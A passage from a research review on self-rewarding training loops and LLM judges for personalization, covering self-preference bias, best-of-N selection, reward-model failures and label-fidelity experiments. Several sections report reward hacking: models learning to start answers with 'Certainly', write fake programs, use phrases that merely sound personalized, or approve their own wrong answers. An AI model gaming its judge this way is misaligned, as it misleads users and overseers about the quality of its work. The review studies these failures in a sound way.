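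loss = C · (DPO loss with best preferred) + (1 − C) · (DPO loss with worst preferred)

Ordinary DPO can always reduce its loss by widening the gap between the two implicit rewards. With C = 0.8, this loss is lowest when the model gives the better-ranked response an 80% chance of being preferred, and widening the gap beyond that point raises the loss. When agreement is lower, training stops widening the gap sooner. However, C is an average over all prompts, so clear and doubtful pairs get the same weight within a round.

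The table shows average accuracy on five sets of science, common-sense and maths questions. In the last column, an external reward model, helped by the correct answers, replaced the self-judgements.

| Base model | Before the loop | Plain loop, one round | Plain loop, two rounds | CREAM, two rounds | External rewards, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% | 50.5% | 59.4% |
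| Llama 3 | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 83.4% | 82.1% |

CREAM prevented the damage that the plain loop did to Llama 2, but it raised the starting score by only about one point, while external rewards raised it by ten. For this weaker model, the regularization mostly limited the harm from bad labels and did little to supply good ones. Llama 3 started with a better judge and gained more.

Successive rounds can also agree on a wrong label. With CREAM, the last two versions of Llama 3 ordered 92% of pairs the same way, but Wang and colleagues put the models' accuracy at ranking responses at no more than 70%. Two successive versions of one model share most of their tendencies. If both rank stiff emails above blunt ones, they will agree on every such pair, and CREAM will treat those labels as reliable.

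### What the theory guarantees

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the first mathematical guarantees for the full loop. They study a simplified version in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of its probability under the current model, so responses the model was already likely to write get higher rewards. Each round repeats the sharpening described earlier, starting from the model the previous round produced.

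Their analysis depends on how confident the starting model is, which they measure with the condition number κ₀, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely response. If that probability is 0.5 for half the prompts and 0.01 for the other half, κ₀ is (2 + 100) / 2 = 51. κ₀ is very large for long responses. Even if the most likely response to every prompt were 100 words long and the model gave each word a probability of 0.9, the whole response would have a probability of about 0.00003, and κ₀ would be about 38,000.

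Their first theorem concerns a single round. It counts a prompt as a failure if the updated model gives its own most likely response a probability of one half or less. For the hardest problems, no method that trains on n samples can push the failure rate much below

√(κ₀ · log|Π| / n)

where |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce. An unsure model therefore needs a great many samples, and one round may fail whatever the algorithm.

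The second theorem covers T rounds with n samples each. Up to logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its most likely response a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here c is the lowest probability that any version of the model gives its top response to any prompt, and γ is the smallest log-probability gap between a top response and its runner-up. The starting model's uncertainty, κ₀, appears only in the second term, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, for example, each round divides that term by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model.

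The formula supports a weaker conclusion, that extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The definition of c includes the starting model, so √κ₀ can never exceed 1/√c, and the term that shrinks with more rounds is never larger than the term that remains. The loop may improve faster in practice, but this inequality does not prove it.

The theorem from Fu and colleagues guarantees only that the model becomes confident in its own most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct or suits the user. A model that tagged every film "comedy" with complete certainty would satisfy it. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external true preference. They describe a later stage of efficient learning, but they still bound the same quantity.

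### Which style wins

Suppose a model writes an email in the user's style with probability 0.2 and in a generic style with probability 0.8, and treat each style as a single response. With β = 1, an ideal round squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. The probability of the user's style falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.64), or about 0.06, and after another round to about 0.004. The theorem assumes a much smaller β, for which it would fall far more in each ideal round.

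As with a single round of sharpening, the arithmetic works in the user's favour if the history in the prompt already makes their style the more likely one:

| Probability of the user's style at the start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.00002 |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

In the ideal update, the response that is most probable at the start wins. A history that raises the probability of the user's style from 0.20 to 0.45 has taught the model a lot, but the loop discards this if another style is still more probable. Dependence on the starting model therefore fades only in the sense that its initial uncertainty is lost.

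Real styles also consist of many possible texts, and the reward applies to each text separately. Suppose the user's style covers six possible emails with a probability of 0.10 each, and the generic style covers two with 0.20 each. The user's style starts with a total probability of 0.60, but squaring the probabilities favours the two generic emails, so the user's share falls to 0.43 after one round and 0.16 after two. A stereotyped style can therefore overtake a more varied one that starts with a higher total probability.

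*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) compares self-training with iterated learning, in which each generation learns a language from the one before. It cites a proof that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a learner's prior biases, provided that learning from examples in a prompt approximates Bayesian inference. In its own experiments, which retrained the weights, some features of language rose and fell instead of drifting in one direction, so the simple arithmetic above describes only a tendency.

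### When exploration prevents collapse

The confidence that Fu and colleagues prove can also be seen as a failure. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, study self-consistency training, which samples several answers to a question and rewards those that agree with the majority. They call it collapse when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, because a correct minority answer can then disappear from the samples. Exploration is any part of the training that keeps probability spread over several answers.

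In their simplest model, a question has n possible answers, the reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it, and a term of strength k pulls the probabilities towards equality. They prove that there are three regimes:

| Strength of exploration | Strength with 15 film tags | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| k below 1/n | Below 0.067 | One answer takes over, almost always the one that led at the start |
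| k between the two limits | 0.067 to 0.268 | The starting probabilities decide between takeover and equality |
| k above n / (4(n − 1)) | Above 0.268 | All answers become equally likely |

With too little exploration, the film-tagger settles on "comedy", and with too much it picks among the 15 tags at random. Between these extremes, exploration that starts early can be weaker and still keep one tag from taking over. When the other tags are equally likely, k must be above 0.17 if the leading tag has a probability of 0.2, and above 0.26 if it has a probability of 0.4.

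Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration cannot change the order of answers if it treats them all alike. It can keep "dark comedy" among the samples, but moving it ahead of "comedy" takes a signal that distinguishes the two, such as a verdict from the user. In their tests with a language model, the leading answer to some questions did change, because all questions shared the same weights and influenced one another. But nothing makes such a change more likely to favour the right answer.

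They also tested a bonus for rare answers on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small pretrained model with an adapter trained on the answer format. They used 128 maths problems, chosen so that the starting model's most common answer was wrong for half of them. Training used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that divides rewards by their spread within each group of samples. As the answers become more alike, this division magnifies the reward for agreeing with the majority. A bonus added before the division is magnified too, but one added afterwards is not, so it has to be two to three times as strong.

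The results matched this prediction. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems that were open at the start collapsed onto one answer. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division cut this to 2% or less, while adding the same bonus after the division left 62% to 77% collapsed.

The bonus prevented collapse but made single samples less accurate, with 36.5% correct compared with 48.1% without it. It also made a correct answer more likely to appear somewhere among 32 samples, which happened for 71.0% of problems with the bonus and 56.1% without. When a separate model chose the best of 32 solutions, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus, 52.6% without it and 60.3% for the model before any of this training. The loop may therefore do more harm than good if an outside judge, which in personalization could be the user, is available to choose among samples.

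### Judges that prefer their own text

These simplified analyses assume that a response's reward rises with its probability. A model that scores responses through a prompt, as in Yuan and colleagues' loop, could in principle give its highest score to a text it would rarely write. Its behavior would be closer to the theory if it had self-preference bias, a tendency to rate its own text, or similar text, higher than the quality warrants.

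Early evidence pointed strongly that way. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) was first released in 2024 and used models from 2023. GPT-4 judged pairs of responses that included one of its own. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other one. Not all of this 52-point difference is bias. People preferred GPT-4's responses in 88% of these comparisons, so a judge that had only learned what a good answer usually looks like would also tend to pick them.

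Models may favour their own text because it is the easiest for them to predict. Wataoka and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. Most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity text more than people did, and did so about equally whether or not they had written it.

More recent judges vary widely in how much they favour their own responses. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of responses that two other models had rated as equally good. It counted how often each judge chose its own response in both display orders, then subtracted a baseline from comparisons between other models' responses. Eight judges favoured their own text, nine favoured other models' text and three were close to neutral. The scores ranged from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to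 −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among the models with a strong bias, having the judge compare responses on five separate qualities and take a majority vote reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%.

The baseline corrects for less than Yang and colleagues suggest. It measures how often a judge consistently picks an arbitrarily chosen response, which on average is half the share of pairs on which its verdict is consistent. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. This hardly matters for a self-rewarding loop, because the model rewards its own way of writing whether it favours its answers for being its own or for being long.

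*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how eight models ranked their own medical answers with how outside judges ranked the same answers. All eight ranked their own more favourably than the outside judges did, and seven still did so without any scoring criteria. Revealing who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding authorship offers little protection. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, found that most judges favoured models from their own family more than people and unrelated judges did.

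Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analyzed an older experiment and found that five models shared a preference for machine-written text, with no sign that they especially preferred their own. Each model had described products, research papers and films, then chosen between the models' descriptions and human-written ones. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. Żatuchin also calculated how much more often each model chose its own descriptions than the text's general appeal and the judge's general leaning would predict. The excess was 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero, and the test would very probably have detected an excess of five points.

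Żatuchin's result helps explain why outside judges may not solve the problem. If most models rate the same kind of prose highly, replacing the self-judge with another model removes only the bias specific to the first model. A user whose writing is unlike any model's would be at a disadvantage with every judge.

### Style, belief and the effect of training

Self-preference seems to rest partly on style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting responses in a different style reduced Llama 3.1 8B's bias score from 18.7% to 7.2%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 3.3% to 1.4%. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) got a similar reduction by replacing words with synonyms. But when the judge itself paraphrased the competing answer, which should have removed all differences in style, its preference for its own answer grew. The paper attributes this to judges also preferring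 answers that express their own beliefs. In a loop for one user, those beliefs could include a mistaken insight about the user, which rewording the answers would not correct.

A self-rewarding loop would be most dangerous if training on generic text also strengthened the judge's preference for it. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers have released versions from every stage of training. Each version wrote short stories and judged stories by the other family.

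Training made the stories more predictable. Surprisal per token, measured by a model from the other family, fell 7% to 9% in OLMo-2's stories and about 24% to 25% in Zephyr's. But no trained judge's preference for the more predictable of two stories grew by as much as one percentage point, although the data don't rule out growth of up to about five points on the most different pairs. The judges did become more sensitive to the stories' length and the order in which they were shown.

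This is the best evidence against a self-reinforcing spiral, at least for judges that answer a question. It doesn't apply to loops that use the model's probabilities as the reward, because there the writer and the judge necessarily change together. The test also covered only two small model families and ten story prompts, and it used ordinary training without any self-rewarding rounds.

After training, the judges in the same study could no longer reliably tell which of two texts was more creative, even when one was a story and the other was the same words in random order. One judge chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. All the judges passed when asked instead which text was better. Nik Khah and Bahreini did not test questions about a particular person's taste, but a developer could run a similar check before using a judge for them.

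### Errors that look like personalization

Judges have many other weaknesses, and *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for them automatically. One model rewrites wrong answers to include a feature that might mislead a judge, and the system records the feature as a bias if the judge then makes more mistakes. It found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small models, including favoring novel information and favoring answers that match a source word for word. A judge that favors word-for-word matches might reward an email for copying phrases from the user's old emails.

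Lai and colleagues used the system to build a harder benchmark, on which four of five strong judges did no better than random guessing. Since the benchmark was designed to mislead judges, this doesn't mean they usually perform so badly. But a self-rewarding loop also optimizes for high scores, so it may exploit some of the same weaknesses without anyone intending it.

Personalization adds a weakness to these loops, because a judge can reward responses that only sound personalized. In *APM* (2026), a benchmark for adapting style to users, Qwen3.5-27B was told to write as if it knew the user well but was given no information about the user. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, had no information about the user either, yet it scored the responses 369% higher for personalization than those written without the instruction. Giving the judge a description of the user reduced the effect but did not eliminate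 it. Similarly, Zhang, Liu and August found that models which often mention a user's attributes also reward such mentions. A model trained in a loop with such a judge could learn to use phrases like "knowing how you like things" and score higher every round without learning anything about the user.

### When the user's style differs from the model's

None of these studies runs a self-rewarding loop for one person and tracks that person's style across rounds. The effect on a user whose style differs from the model's is therefore inferred from separate findings.

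Suppose a user writes short, blunt emails, but only 20% of the model's drafts are blunt and the rest are courteous. With four drafts per prompt, as in Yuan and colleagues' loop, 59% of prompts produce at least one blunt draft. If the judge favours courteous prose, a blunt draft will tend to score lowest and become the rejected response in the pair. DPO then makes blunt drafts rarer. If their probability falls as in the earlier example, only 22% of prompts produce one after the first round, and 1.6% after the second. By then, even a judge that matched the user's preferences perfectly would rarely have a blunt draft to choose.

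The user's history could prevent this in two ways. It might make blunt drafts the most likely ones from the start, or it might give the judge evidence that this user prefers them. The second effect seems doubtful for small models, since Llama 3.1 8B became only slightly more accurate as a judge when given a user's earlier choices. The direction of the bias also depends on the model. A judge that undervalues its own text, as nine of the 20 in Yang and colleagues' study did, might favour the blunt draft, though for reasons unrelated to the user.

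DITTO also trains in repeated rounds, but it is much less exposed to this problem because the user's own texts are the preferred responses in most of its pairs. Training on those texts moves the model back towards the user's writing, even if its drafts become generic. A self-rewarding loop could do the same by including some of the user's texts in every round.

Researchers could test directly whether self-preference matters by running the same loop for two groups of users, one whose writing resembles the model's and one whose doesn't. After each round, they could measure the probability the model assigns to texts by each user that were not used in the loop. If it does matter, this probability should fall more for the second group, and the drop should be smaller when a judge with different tastes replaces the model as judge.

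## How errors in self-judgement reach the result

A judge that favours generic prose does the least harm when it only chooses among finished responses, because a bad choice affects only one answer and does not change the model. If the model trains on the judge's choices, the same errors also affect its later answers, and in a self-rewarding loop they can also change the judge.

### Choosing the best of N responses

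In best-of-N selection, a model writes N responses to one request, a judge scores them, and the user sees only the response with the highest score. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, derived a formula for how much this helps. Let μ be the average quality of the responses for this user, σ their standard deviation, and ρ the correlation between the judge's scores and the true quality. The response that the judge picks then has an expected quality of about

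μ + ρ · σ · c · √(ln N)

where c is a constant no greater than √2.

The highest of N scores is typically about c · √(ln N) standard deviations above the average score. But a response that scores k standard deviations above average is expected to be only ρ · k standard deviations above average in quality, because part of its high score is the judge's error. The gain from selection in the formula is therefore proportional to ρ.

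Suppose a user's ratings of the model's email drafts would follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The table shows the expected rating of the draft the judge picks.

| Judge's correlation with the user's ratings | 1 draft | 5 drafts | 10 drafts | 30 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect judge) | 50 | 61.6 | 65.4 | 70.4 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 54.7 | 56.2 | 58.2 |
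| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| −0.2 | 50 | 47.7 | 46.9 | 45.9 |

With a correlation of 0.4, the judge delivers 40% of the gain that a perfect judge would, however many drafts there are. With a correlation of 0, generating thirty drafts takes thirty times as much compute as generating one and gives no better result. With −0.2, every additional draft makes the result worse, because the judge has more bad drafts to choose from. Extra drafts are also a poor substitute for a better judge. Doubling the gain from 30 drafts would require raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.8 or generating more than 20,000 drafts.

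The formula assumes that the judge is equally reliable at every level of quality. Zhang and He point out that the judge's scores usually correlate less with true quality among the best responses, which matter most for selection, so real gains tend to be smaller than it predicts. A constant correlation also cannot produce a curve in which true quality rises and then falls as candidates are added. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines this case, in which the judge's scores keep rising after true quality starts to decline. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the pattern in ordinary best-of-N selection. A user's emails could thus improve with up to, say, ten drafts to choose from and get worse beyond that, because a larger pool contains more drafts that the judge overrates.

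### Two ways a personal judge fails

Zhang and He tested the formula on five writing tasks from LaMP and LongLaMP, using the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories in each. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B generated 30 responses per request, with items from the user's history in its prompt. The judges were separate, smaller reward models trained to predict each response's ROUGE score against the text the user wrote, so ROUGE was both their training target and the oracle reward. A pooled judge was trained on all users' data, and each personal judge on one user's.

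On scholarly titles and product reviews, always choosing the best of 5 to 10 responses beat a model fine-tuned for each user, so good responses were available. Neither kind of judge came close to choosing this well, and Zhang and He traced this to two failures.

Some personal judges gave nearly the same score to everything. On product reviews, the correlation was below 0.1 for five of the 20 users with personal judges, and for none with the pooled judge. This failure tends to happen when a user's training responses all have similar ROUGE scores, because a judge can then keep its training error low by always predicting the average. Its choices then become close to random. On headlines, personal judges failed this way for 33% of the users whose scores varied little and for 7% of the others.

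A judge can also fail by ranking worse responses above better ones. On scholarly titles, the pooled judge's scores correlated negatively with quality on 46% of queries, and the personal judges' scores on 37%. Zhang and He call this reward hacking, but a judge that scored at random would also have a negative correlation on about half of all queries, so the 46% is mainly evidence that the pooled judge was close to useless on this task. Some of the reversals do seem real. With 30 responses per query, the negative correlations would average about −0.15 by chance alone, and the pooled judge's averaged −0.26. The evidence is clearer on headlines, where the pooled judge did worse than a random choice. When the prompt combined a description of the user with history items, the judge's pick from 30 headlines scored 0.316 on ROUGE, compared with 0.376 for a random pick.

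Zhang and He combine both failures in one number. If α is the share of users with near-constant scores, β the share of the remaining queries with a negative correlation, and ρ₊ and ρ₋ the average positive and negative correlations, then

effective correlation = (1 − α) · [ (1 − β) · ρ₊ − β · |ρ₋| ]

For the pooled judge on scholarly titles, the formula gives 0.83 × (0.54 × 0.300 − 0.46 × 0.261) = 0.035, so the judge delivers only 3.5% of the possible gain. Across all tasks and judges, the formula's predictions differed from the observed ROUGE scores by about 3% on average and 9% in the worst case. Zhang and He measured the correlations on the same evaluation data used to test the predictions, so the close fit is stronger evidence that the formula has the right form than that it can predict results on new data.

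A general-purpose judge did no better. Given a description of the user, Qwen3-4B picked the better of two headlines 49.9% of the time. Letting it choose among 30 headlines raised ROUGE by only 1.3%, close to what the formula predicts for a correlation near zero.

### A judge that learns how uncertain it is

Zhang and He's remedy is a personal reward model that predicts two numbers for each response, its quality m and a variance s² that expresses how uncertain the prediction is. If y is the response's true score, training minimizes

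½ · log(s²) + (y − m)² / (2s²)

Suppose the model predicts 0.10 for a headline that scored 0.30. If the model was confident, with s = 0.05, the loss is 5.0. If it was unsure, with s = 0.20, the loss is −1.1, and the gradient on the predicted quality is only a sixteenth as large. Examples that the model can't explain therefore have less influence on what it learns. The logarithm in the first term grows with s, which keeps the model from assigning high uncertainty to every example. Another term in the loss trains the model to separate good responses from slightly worse ones.

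This largely removed both failures. Averaged over the five tasks, the share of users with near-constant scores fell from 15% to zero, and the share of queries with a negative correlation fell from 25% to 6%. The effective correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.61. When the judge chose among 30 responses with only a description of the user in the prompt, it closed 51% to 76% of the gap between random and perfect selection, depending on the task. When the prompt also contained history items, the judge closed 60% to 84% of the gap.

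Zhang and He's uncertainty estimate helped only during training. When they also subtracted s from each score at selection time, the ROUGE score on headlines fell from 0.179 to 0.175, and subtracting twice as much lowered it to 0.169. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports the opposite: subtracting an uncertainty estimate prevented the decline that otherwise occurs with many candidates. The results may conflict because the two estimates measure different things. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, uncertainty is high for responses unlike those the judge usually receives, whereas Zhang and He's variance reflects how large the judge's errors tend to be.

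A related method, in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), represents each user as a probability distribution over possible tastes and weakens its predictions when that distribution is wide. In most settings, its confidence matched its accuracy better than a standard Bradley-Terry model's did. Its lead over the best competing method was largest, at only 1.9%, for users with a single history item.

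Short histories are a serious problem for Zhang and He's judge too. They retrained it for headlines on part of each user's data, and a random choice would have scored about 0.128:

| Share of the user's data | Judge's overall correlation with ROUGE | ROUGE of the choice from 30 headlines |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.130 |
| 25% | 0.78 | 0.136 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.141 |
| 100% | 0.92 | 0.179 |

Half the data gave only about a quarter of the gain, although these users had the longest histories in the benchmark. Someone with a few dozen texts might gain almost nothing. In the table, a correlation of 0.67 brought almost no improvement. This overall correlation probably reflects how well the judge can tell easy articles from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between 30 headlines for the same article. A developer checking whether a judge is good enough should therefore measure the correlation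 among responses to the same request.

ROUGE counts only shared words, so Zhang and He repeated the headline test with a measure based on similarity of meaning. The uncertainty-aware judge's choices scored 0.392, random choices 0.372 and the pooled judge's choices 0.348. This is the same order as with ROUGE, though Zhang and He did not ask the users which headline they preferred.

### A ranker without preference labels

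*Rethinking Personalized Generation* trains a much smaller judge, a ranker with between 1 and 30 million parameters. The ranker takes as input the activations that the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B produces for the request, the user's profile and each response, rather than the text itself. For every training request, the model writes 64 responses, and the ranker learns to predict each one's ROUGE-L similarity to the user's own text. Training therefore needs no preference labels, but it does need a text specific to the user for every request. One ranker serves all users of a dataset.

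The researchers tested the ranker on nine datasets, with 64 responses per request. General reward models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters achieved at most 23% of the gain from perfect selection, and on scholarly titles one of them made steadily worse choices as the number of responses grew. The largest version of the ranker achieved between 12% and 66%. An 8-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on the same kind of data did somewhat better, at 22% to 70%, but took about 10,000 times as long to score the responses. The ranker's choices also scored higher than the general reward models' choices on BLEU, a different measure of word overlap that the ranker had not been trained to predict.

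However, the ranker's choices seem to depend very little on who the user is. When the researchers gave the ranker another user's profile, the ROUGE-L score of its choices changed by no more than 0.0008 on the three datasets of product and place recommendations. The swap had just as little effect on personal reward models trained on labelled comparisons. The researchers attribute this to the 64 responses already being personalized, because the model had the right profile in its prompt when it wrote them. The ranker then only had to find the response closest to a real user's text, and it may have relied largely on features that such texts share.

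### From a bad choice to a wrong label

In best-of-N selection, any positive correlation between the judge's scores and response quality helps on average. Training is more sensitive to scoring errors. Suppose the model writes five responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones become a preference pair. If scores and quality are normally distributed, a judge with a correlation of 0.4 labels about 24% of these pairs the wrong way round. The error rate rises to 50% at a correlation of 0 and 63% at −0.2.

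*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that ordinary DPO's performance drops rapidly as the share of reversed labels grows. Performance dropped less with training losses designed to tolerate wrong labels. This damage can occur in a single round of training, before the trained model has affected its judge.

To study the feedback, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, introduced self-reward fidelity, which measures how often a model's rewards for its own current answers agree with the oracle reward. If r is the model's reward for an answer and o is the oracle's, both between 0 and 1, then

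fidelity = average of ( 1 − |o − r| )

When the model and the user can only say yes or no to an answer, fidelity is the share of answers on which they agree. It is measured on the model's current answers, so it can fall either because the model becomes a worse judge or because it starts writing the kinds of answers it has always misjudged.

A judge can have high fidelity without being useful. In Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, the oracle rated 89.9% of the starting model's answers safe, and the judge's fidelity was 84.8%. A judge that called every answer safe would have had a fidelity of about 90%, but it would have produced no preference pairs because every answer would have had the same score. Fidelity therefore needs to be read alongside a measure of whether the judge can tell good answers from bad ones.

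### Flipping the labels

The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, apparently the instruction-tuned version, in a loop like the one Yuan and colleagues introduced. The model wrote five answers to each safety-related question and judged each answer safe or unsafe. GPT-5 served as the oracle. To control the fidelity, Zhu and colleagues reversed a random share of the verdicts that agreed with GPT-5, or corrected a share of those that didn't.

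The share of safe answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds when the labels were unchanged, and reached 95.6% when most of the wrong verdicts were corrected. Reversing one in twenty correct verdicts lowered the initial fidelity from 84.8% to 80.6% and reduced the improvement to 0.3 points. At an initial fidelity of 76.3%, the share of safe answers fell by 6.1 points, and at 72.1% it fell by 13.3. At 17.0%, most verdicts were wrong, so the model was being trained to prefer unsafe answers, and only 11.6% of its answers were safe.

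These losses could come from the wrong labels themselves or from their effects on later rounds of the loop. Zhu and colleagues separated the two with a frozen-judge control. Both versions of the experiment shared the same first round, including the reversed verdicts, and no verdicts were reversed after that. In one version, the updated model judged its own answers in later rounds. In the other, a copy of the original model did all the judging while the answering model kept training. The table gives changes in the share of safe answers, in percentage points. The first-round figures were calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

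| Correct verdicts reversed | Initial fidelity | First round, shared | Next two rounds, updated judge | Next two rounds, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | About 0 |
| 10% | 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | About 0 |
| 15% | 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 80% | 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

The first round still improved the answers when 5% or 10% of the correct verdicts were reversed. The harm came later, after the reversals had stopped, and only when the judge was updated along with the model. At 72.1%, the answers lost a further 12.8 points with the updated judge and 0.1 with the frozen one. A developer who checked the answers after one round could therefore conclude that a loop was working when it had already begun to fail.

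This is likely because the same weights produce both the answers and the verdicts. Training on wrong labels changes these weights, which can make the next verdicts less accurate, and the model then trains on those verdicts. Zhu and colleagues prove that a small training step makes the judge worse whenever the update for the answers points against the direction that would improve the judging. Their proof covers only one step, and they leave a theory of collapse over many rounds to later work.

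The exact thresholds apply only to this model and task. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B started with a fidelity of 71.8%, and its share of safe answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4% without any reversed labels. CREAM's consistency check raised the final share only to 56.4%. Qwen3-4B started with a fidelity of 78.5%, below the level at which Llama-3.1-8B stopped improving on safety, but still improved slightly on a set of science questions. Zhu and colleagues also found that changing only the training prompts could make a stable loop decline.

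None of these experiments involved individual users. People agree far more about safety than about how an email should sound, and GPT-5's verdicts are a reasonable substitute for the truth about safety. For personalization, the oracle would have to be the user. The personal judges described earlier were right in roughly 56% to 76% of difficult comparisons. These figures are mostly below the range where Llama-3.1-8B began to decline, though accuracy on pairs is a different measure from agreement on single answers.

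### Random errors and consistent ones

Zhu and colleagues reversed verdicts at random, whereas a judge that misreads a user repeats the same mistake. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of error in reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems, where every answer can be checked exactly. Random errors in the reward slowed training but hardly affected the final result. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' frozen-judge control, since in both cases the judge did not change during training.

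The effects of consistent errors were less predictable. When the reward wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to begin their answers with it and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", they learned to write pretend programs with made-up results, and their accuracy fell to almost zero. The overall error rate did not predict the outcome. In one comparison, a reward with more mistakes, spread evenly on both sides of the correct answer, only held back improvement, while a version with fewer mistakes, all on one side, led to collapse.

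Wrongly rejecting good answers did little lasting harm in these experiments. When the reward rejected correct answers written in a certain format, the models dropped the format and still learned the arithmetic. But in personalization, the user may want the style that the reward rejects, such as bluntness in an email.

A mistaken insight would also produce consistent errors, for example if a model wrongly concludes that the film-tagger loves bleak films. Such a loop could start to fail at a higher or lower fidelity than in the label-flipping experiment. One could test this by repeating that experiment with the same overall error rate, but with all the errors following from one false belief about a user.

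### When answers learn to convince the judge

Freezing the judge limits the damage but doesn't remove its mistakes, and the answering model can learn to exploit them. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about school maths problems. The model had to answer without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, it approved 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. A frozen copy of the original judge accepted 89% of the wrong answers after one round, up from 65% before training. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the approval rate did not inflate.

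Adding judges from other model families gave little protection. After training, judges from three families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. Zhou argues that such judges all respond to how plausible an answer looks, so they tend to misjudge the same answers.

The judge's approval rate can exceed the model's accuracy by no more than the share of wrong answers. This may be why freezing the judge worked so well for Zhu and colleagues, whose model gave safe answers 90% of the time and so left few wrong answers for the judge to approve. The gap can be much larger in personalization. A model that correctly names a user's film tag 40% of the time could, in the worst case, approve all of its answers even though about 60% are wrong.

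Zhou's most effective remedy was to have the judge give its own answer before comparing it with the one under review, which cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. A judge of film tags could do the same by predicting the user's tag first. But the remedy depends on how well the judge can solve the problem itself. In Zhou's analysis, an independent judge that is right 93% of the time accepts at most 7% of wrong answers, while one that is right 40% of the time might accept up to 60%. And if the judge works from the same false insight as the writer, it will often predict the same wrong tag. Emails have no single right answer, so it is unclear what answer the judge should give first.

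A judge that changes with the model can become more accurate. In *J-Zero* (2026), the judge's average accuracy on a standard test for reward models rose from 92.6% to 94.0% during training, with the largest gain on chat. That judge was very accurate to begin with, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that loops improve when initial fidelity is high.

### Protecting the judge during training

Zhu and colleagues propose a defence that lets the model learn new answers while limiting how much its judging changes. At the start of each round, the defence calculates which directions of change in the weights would most directly alter the model's verdicts on 16 fixed questions with answers. During training, it halves every update's component along those directions. For example, if only the first coordinate of an update affects the verdicts, an update of (4, 3) becomes (2, 3).

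For Llama-3.2-3B, which had collapsed without any tampering, the defence raised the final share of safe answers from 45.4% to 84.4%, below the 88.6% at the start. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose loop was already stable, the defence lowered the share by 0.3 points, while freezing the judge entirely lowered it by 0.7. A frozen judge cannot improve, and in the ordinary loop this model's fidelity had risen from 84.8% to 91.1%.

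The defence needs no outside labels, but without them it can't distinguish useful changes in judging from harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues found that 45% of what it removed from the stable loop would have made the verdicts more accurate, 40% would have made them less accurate, and the rest was unclear. This is a serious drawback for a single user. If the model starts with a false belief about what the user likes, both the defence and a frozen judge tend to preserve that belief, and it shapes the labels in every round.

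### Checking the judge against the user

Only comparison with the user's own verdicts can reveal such a belief, but a small number of verdicts may be enough. Zhu and colleagues estimated the fidelity of Llama-3.1-8B from samples of checked answers. The estimates varied by one to two points around the true figure with 256 answers, and by three to four points with 32.

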